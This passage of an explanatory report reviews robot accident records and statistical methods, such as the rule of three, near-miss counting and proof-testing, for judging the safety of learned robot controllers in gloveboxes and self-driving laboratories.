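Researchers have searched several sets of official records for robot accidents. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) uses a national census of deaths at work. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) uses the severe injury reports that US employers send to OSHA. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) uses insurance claims, which include many minor injuries. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* covers accidents that injured operators in South Korea.

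| Study | Years | Cases | Main pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | 1992–2017 | 41 deaths | At least 24 happened during maintenance |
| Sanders and colleagues | 2015–2022 | 77 accidents with 93 injuries | Mainly finger amputations and fractures |
| Suresh and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 1,076 claims | 58% involved contact with objects or equipment |
| *Critical Hazard Factors* | 2009–2019 | 369 accidents | More than 95% happened in manufacturing |

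The accident records give the clearest evidence about maintenance. They describe the work in 17 of the 24 maintenance deaths, and in 12 of those 17, the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. OSHA also warns that many robot accidents happen during programming, maintenance, testing, setup or adjustment.

Layne describes several deaths in which nobody had properly shut down the robot and locked its power off. One worker entered a die-casting cell with the power on, and the robot's arm struck them. Another was on top of a robot, looking for tools, when the moulding machine started a cycle. A third was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started moving again.

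Freeing a jammed arm in a glovebox is the same kind of job. A learned controller may also make it harder to predict how the arm will move if it restarts. Locking the power off protects the worker regardless of what the controller would have done, as long as springs or brakes hold the arm and its container in place.

In the first recorded robot death in the United States, in 1979, a robot arm struck a worker and kept running, and nobody found the worker for 30 minutes. An arm in a glovebox should stop after an unexpected impact and alert someone, even if its next movement looks normal.

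The accident records support keeping people out of a robot's reach while it has power, but they don't show what share of injuries involved a bypassed guard. Only about a quarter of the death records mention a safety cage, cell or light curtain. For 590 of the 1,076 Ohio claims, Suresh and colleagues could not determine whether the robot had a cage. Of the rest, 336 involved uncaged robots and 150 involved caged ones, but a worker hurt inside a cage may have bypassed the guard or may have had permission to be there.

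The Ohio data also include 93 claims for exposure to harmful substances or environments, a category that covers heat and electricity as well as chemicals. These claims cost $782 on average, compared with $7,718 for all robot claims, so most of the recorded injuries were probably minor. But early claims may badly understate the harm from toxic dust or radiation, which can cause illness years later.

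### Why learned control is missing from the records

None of these studies can separate learned controllers from conventional ones. Layne found that most of the deaths appeared to involve traditional industrial robots. Suresh and colleagues classified 34 claims as involving "autonomous or automatic" robots, but that category doesn't depend on whether a robot's controller was learned. Their example is an automated guided vehicle that ran over a worker's hand, and such a vehicle may follow a programmed route.

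Even identifying robot-related deaths in the records is difficult. The national injury classification had no separate code for robots in the years Layne studied, so Layne searched short written descriptions for words such as "robot" and "driverless". This search would have missed a death if the description called the robot a "machine". In *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety*, NIOSH, the US institute for research on workplace safety, suggests a standard classification for robot injuries.

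A code for robots in accident records would help, but it would not show whether a learned controller was running the robot. Suresh and colleagues suggest recording the model number, but that would not be enough either, because the same arm can run a fixed program in one factory and a learned controller in another. Accident forms should therefore also have fields for the software controlling the robot, its version, and whether a person was steering.

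### Self-driving laboratories

There seems to be no public count of accidents or near misses in self-driving laboratories. The lack of published accident reports doesn't show that these laboratories are safe, because a laboratory may have no reason to publicly report a small spill or a vial that a robot nearly dropped.

*Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) compares self-driving laboratories with other autonomous technologies, such as cars, and calls for prioritizing safety as the laboratories take on more kinds of chemistry. Its concerns range from near misses to catastrophic failures. Existing tests, such as those that stage hazards in chemistry laboratories, can show whether a system responds to a problem, but not how often problems arise in normal work.

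Shared reporting would help laboratories identify rare faults. If a fault occurs once in 2,000 experiments, a laboratory that runs 500 a year would see it about once every four years and might dismiss it as bad luck. Twenty such laboratories together would see it about five times a year. If they all reported the material, the software version and the safeguard that stopped the accident, they could recognise the pattern and fix the fault.

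Laboratories that report accidents would also need to report how many experiments they ran, because ten dropped vials in 1,000 experiments is a much higher accident rate than ten in a million. Anonymous reports might encourage laboratories to take part, although the details of an unusual experiment could still reveal who ran it.

### How long a clean record has to be

A robot that has never had an accident may be safe, or it may not have worked for long enough. Statistics can show how high its accident rate could still be. If accidents happen independently at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of having none in $N$ hours is $e^{-\lambda N}$. To find the upper limit at 95% confidence, engineers set this chance to 5%:

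$$e^{-\lambda N} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

Under the rule of three, a site needs 300,000 accident-free hours to show that a robot has less than one accident in 100,000 hours. A single robot working day and night would take 34 years to reach that total.

The 95% means that a clean record of this length would occur less than 5% of the time if the true rate were above the limit, not that the robot has a 95% chance of being safe.

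An accident during the test doesn't make the record useless, but it does increase the number of hours needed:

| Accidents during the test | Upper limit on the rate | Hours needed to show less than 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/N | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/N | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/N | 630,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/N | 775,000 |

The same rule works for trips instead of hours. Suppose the glovebox arm makes 2,500 trips in its first year without spilling powder. The true rate could still be as high as 3 spills in 2,500 trips, or about three a year. To show by experience alone that the arm spills less than once a century, the site would have to run it for 300 years without a spill. Site trials are far shorter. Even if nothing had gone wrong in the 19.5 hours of missions at JET, the upper limit would have been about one accident every 6.5 hours.

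Tests of individual safeguards are valuable because they provide evidence without waiting for rare accidents. Engineers can measure in an afternoon how hard the arm pushes and whether a guard rail can withstand it.

### When the software changes

The rule of three assumes a constant accident rate, but an update to the learned controller can change that rate. If a site uses its robot for 2,000 hours a year and installs a new version every three months, each version gets only 500 hours of use. If a version has no accidents in that time, its accident rate could still, by the rule of three, be as high as one in about 167 hours.

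An improvement can also make the old record less relevant. The motor factory's 99.4% success rate, for example, comes from the software the engineers used before they fixed the cable problem.

Resetting the whole system's record to zero after every software update would be too strict. A new controller doesn't weaken the window, so the site can keep counting the hours for the window's seal. If the change is small, the site may also give the old controller's record some weight, though it is hard to say how much. A site should therefore keep separate records for each safeguard and each software version, and install updates less often when the robot handles open containers.

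A new task can also change the accident rate, even when the software stays the same. A thousand safe trips with a heavy steel container provide little evidence about how safely the robot will carry a light glass one.

### Accidents that nobody records

Under-reporting makes an accident record look cleaner than it should. During a 2015 inspection of Amazon's Robbinsville warehouse, OSHA found 26 injuries from a four-month period that were missing from the official logs, according to Type Investigations. Workers confirmed that supervisors had discouraged them from reporting injuries. OSHA fined Amazon $7,000.

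Recorded injuries rose nearly fourfold the following year, then fell back to the 2015 level a year later. A regional safety manager attributed the rise to over-recording. Amazon denied trying to keep injury numbers low and said it took "an aggressive stance on recording injuries". Either way, the injury count seems to have depended heavily on recording practices, so it is weak evidence of how safe the warehouse was.

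Other warehouses also had recording problems. OSHA cited Amazon for failing to record injuries and illnesses properly at six warehouses after inspections that began in July 2022, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Federal safety inspections at six Amazon warehouse facilities*.

The Ohio claims have gaps for other reasons. The state insurer doesn't cover most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves, and fear of retaliation may keep workers from filing claims. Suresh and colleagues therefore treat their total as an undercount.

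If people report only a share $r$ of accidents, the upper limit on the true rate after $N$ hours without a report is $3/(rN)$. If they report half, it takes 600,000 hours without a report to show that the rate is below one accident per 100,000 hours, compared with 300,000 if they report every accident. The share is usually unknown, so the calculation is better for testing how much under-reporting would matter than for correcting the record.

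Some accidents go unrecorded even when everyone is honest. The Los Alamos worker with the contaminated finger seemed to have escaped injury until a urine test 12 days later showed otherwise. A glovebox site should therefore count what contamination checks and the balance reveal, as well as the spills people see.

### Counting near misses

Near misses are events that could have caused harm but didn't, such as a dangerous command that the safety filter blocked. They are more common than accidents, so they reveal changes sooner. If a filter that normally blocks about 10 commands a year blocks 20 or more, chance is a poor explanation, because at the old rate that would happen only about once in 300 years. By contrast, if releases of hazardous material doubled from one to two a century, the site would probably not notice for decades.

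Engineers can also learn what to fix from near misses. The Indiana worker told Wired about dropping a can of bear repellent that did not rupture. If a warehouse recorded every drop like this, it could change the packaging before a can burst.

A site shouldn't assume a fixed ratio of near misses to accidents. A new controller might make fewer small mistakes but more serious ones. A more sensitive monitor would raise the near-miss count without making the robot more dangerous, and a broken one would lower it. If managers reward staff for low counts, staff may stop reporting near misses. A site should therefore grade each near miss by how much harm it could have done and record which safeguard stopped it.

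### What chemical plants do better

Regular testing is a better way than accident records to measure safeguards that rarely have to act, because it can reveal failures before an accident. In a chemical plant, a shutdown valve may stay open for years and then have to close in an emergency. If it has stuck, workers may not notice during normal operation, so technicians close it at regular intervals to check.

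Suppose hidden faults develop at a rate of $\lambda$ a year, and technicians test the valve every $T$ years. A fault can begin at any point between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. The probability of failure on demand is therefore about

$$\text{PFD} \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

With one fault every 50 years and an annual test, the valve fails about 1 time in 100 when it is needed. Testing it every three months lowers this to about 1 in 400. Both figures depend on the test detecting every fault and technicians repairing the valve immediately.

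Companies can estimate the fault rate by pooling their records. One plant with 20 such valves would find a fault about every two and a half years, while a group of plants with 5,000 would find about 100 a year. Oil and gas companies have shared equipment failure data this way since the 1980s through a project called OREDA.

This approach also works well for the glovebox's conventional safeguards. Engineers can regularly test whether the furnace interlock holds the door shut, whether the brakes hold the arm and whether the gripper keeps its grip without power. Sites that use the same parts can combine their results, as long as radiation and dust affect those parts in similar ways.

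The method works less well for a learned controller. A valve has one safety task, and a test can repeat it almost exactly. The controller faces a slightly different scene on every trip, so picking up one container correctly doesn't show that it will recognise another behind a glass beaker. Records from several sites would also mix different cameras, containers and software versions.

A site can still adopt regular testing. After every software update, it could repeat a fixed set of difficult transfers in a mock-up with harmless powder. If the updated controller did worse, the site could keep the old version. Good results would not establish a failure rate for real work, because developers may improve the controller on those transfers without improving it elsewhere.

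### The missing comparison with manual work

A robot doesn't need a perfect record to be safer than a person working in a glovebox, but comparing them requires an accident rate for each. Eight glove breaches and failures were reported at Los Alamos in about a year, but calculating a rate would also require the number of hours people worked in gloveboxes. The Ohio claims fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have contributed. They could not calculate injury rates, however, because they lacked reliable employee numbers for every employer.

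Suppose a site has good records and knows that manual work causes one spill in 10,000 transfers. The robot would need 30,000 transfers without a spill to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate is lower. At 2,500 transfers a year, this would take 12 years. If the manual rate is unknown, even a long record without spills can't show how much safer the robot is.

The robot and the people also have to be doing comparable work. If engineers give the robot the newest gloveboxes and leave the cluttered ones to people, the robot may look safer just because its job is easier.

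Robots can also change the work that people still do. Futurism's *Injuries Went Up When Amazon Deployed Warehouse Robots* describes an investigation by the news organisation Reveal, which found from internal Amazon documents that serious injuries kept rising after the company introduced robots. This doesn't show that robots were hitting more people. Futurism also blames demanding quotas, and people may get hurt more often if they have to keep up with a faster system.

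A robot in a glovebox could reduce routine exposure but add other work, such as freeing the robot, cleaning and repairs. A site should start recording spills, contamination and injuries in manual work at least a year before it installs the robot. It can then compare the totals per completed transfer before and after installation, including any harm to people who maintain the robot or reach in to free it.
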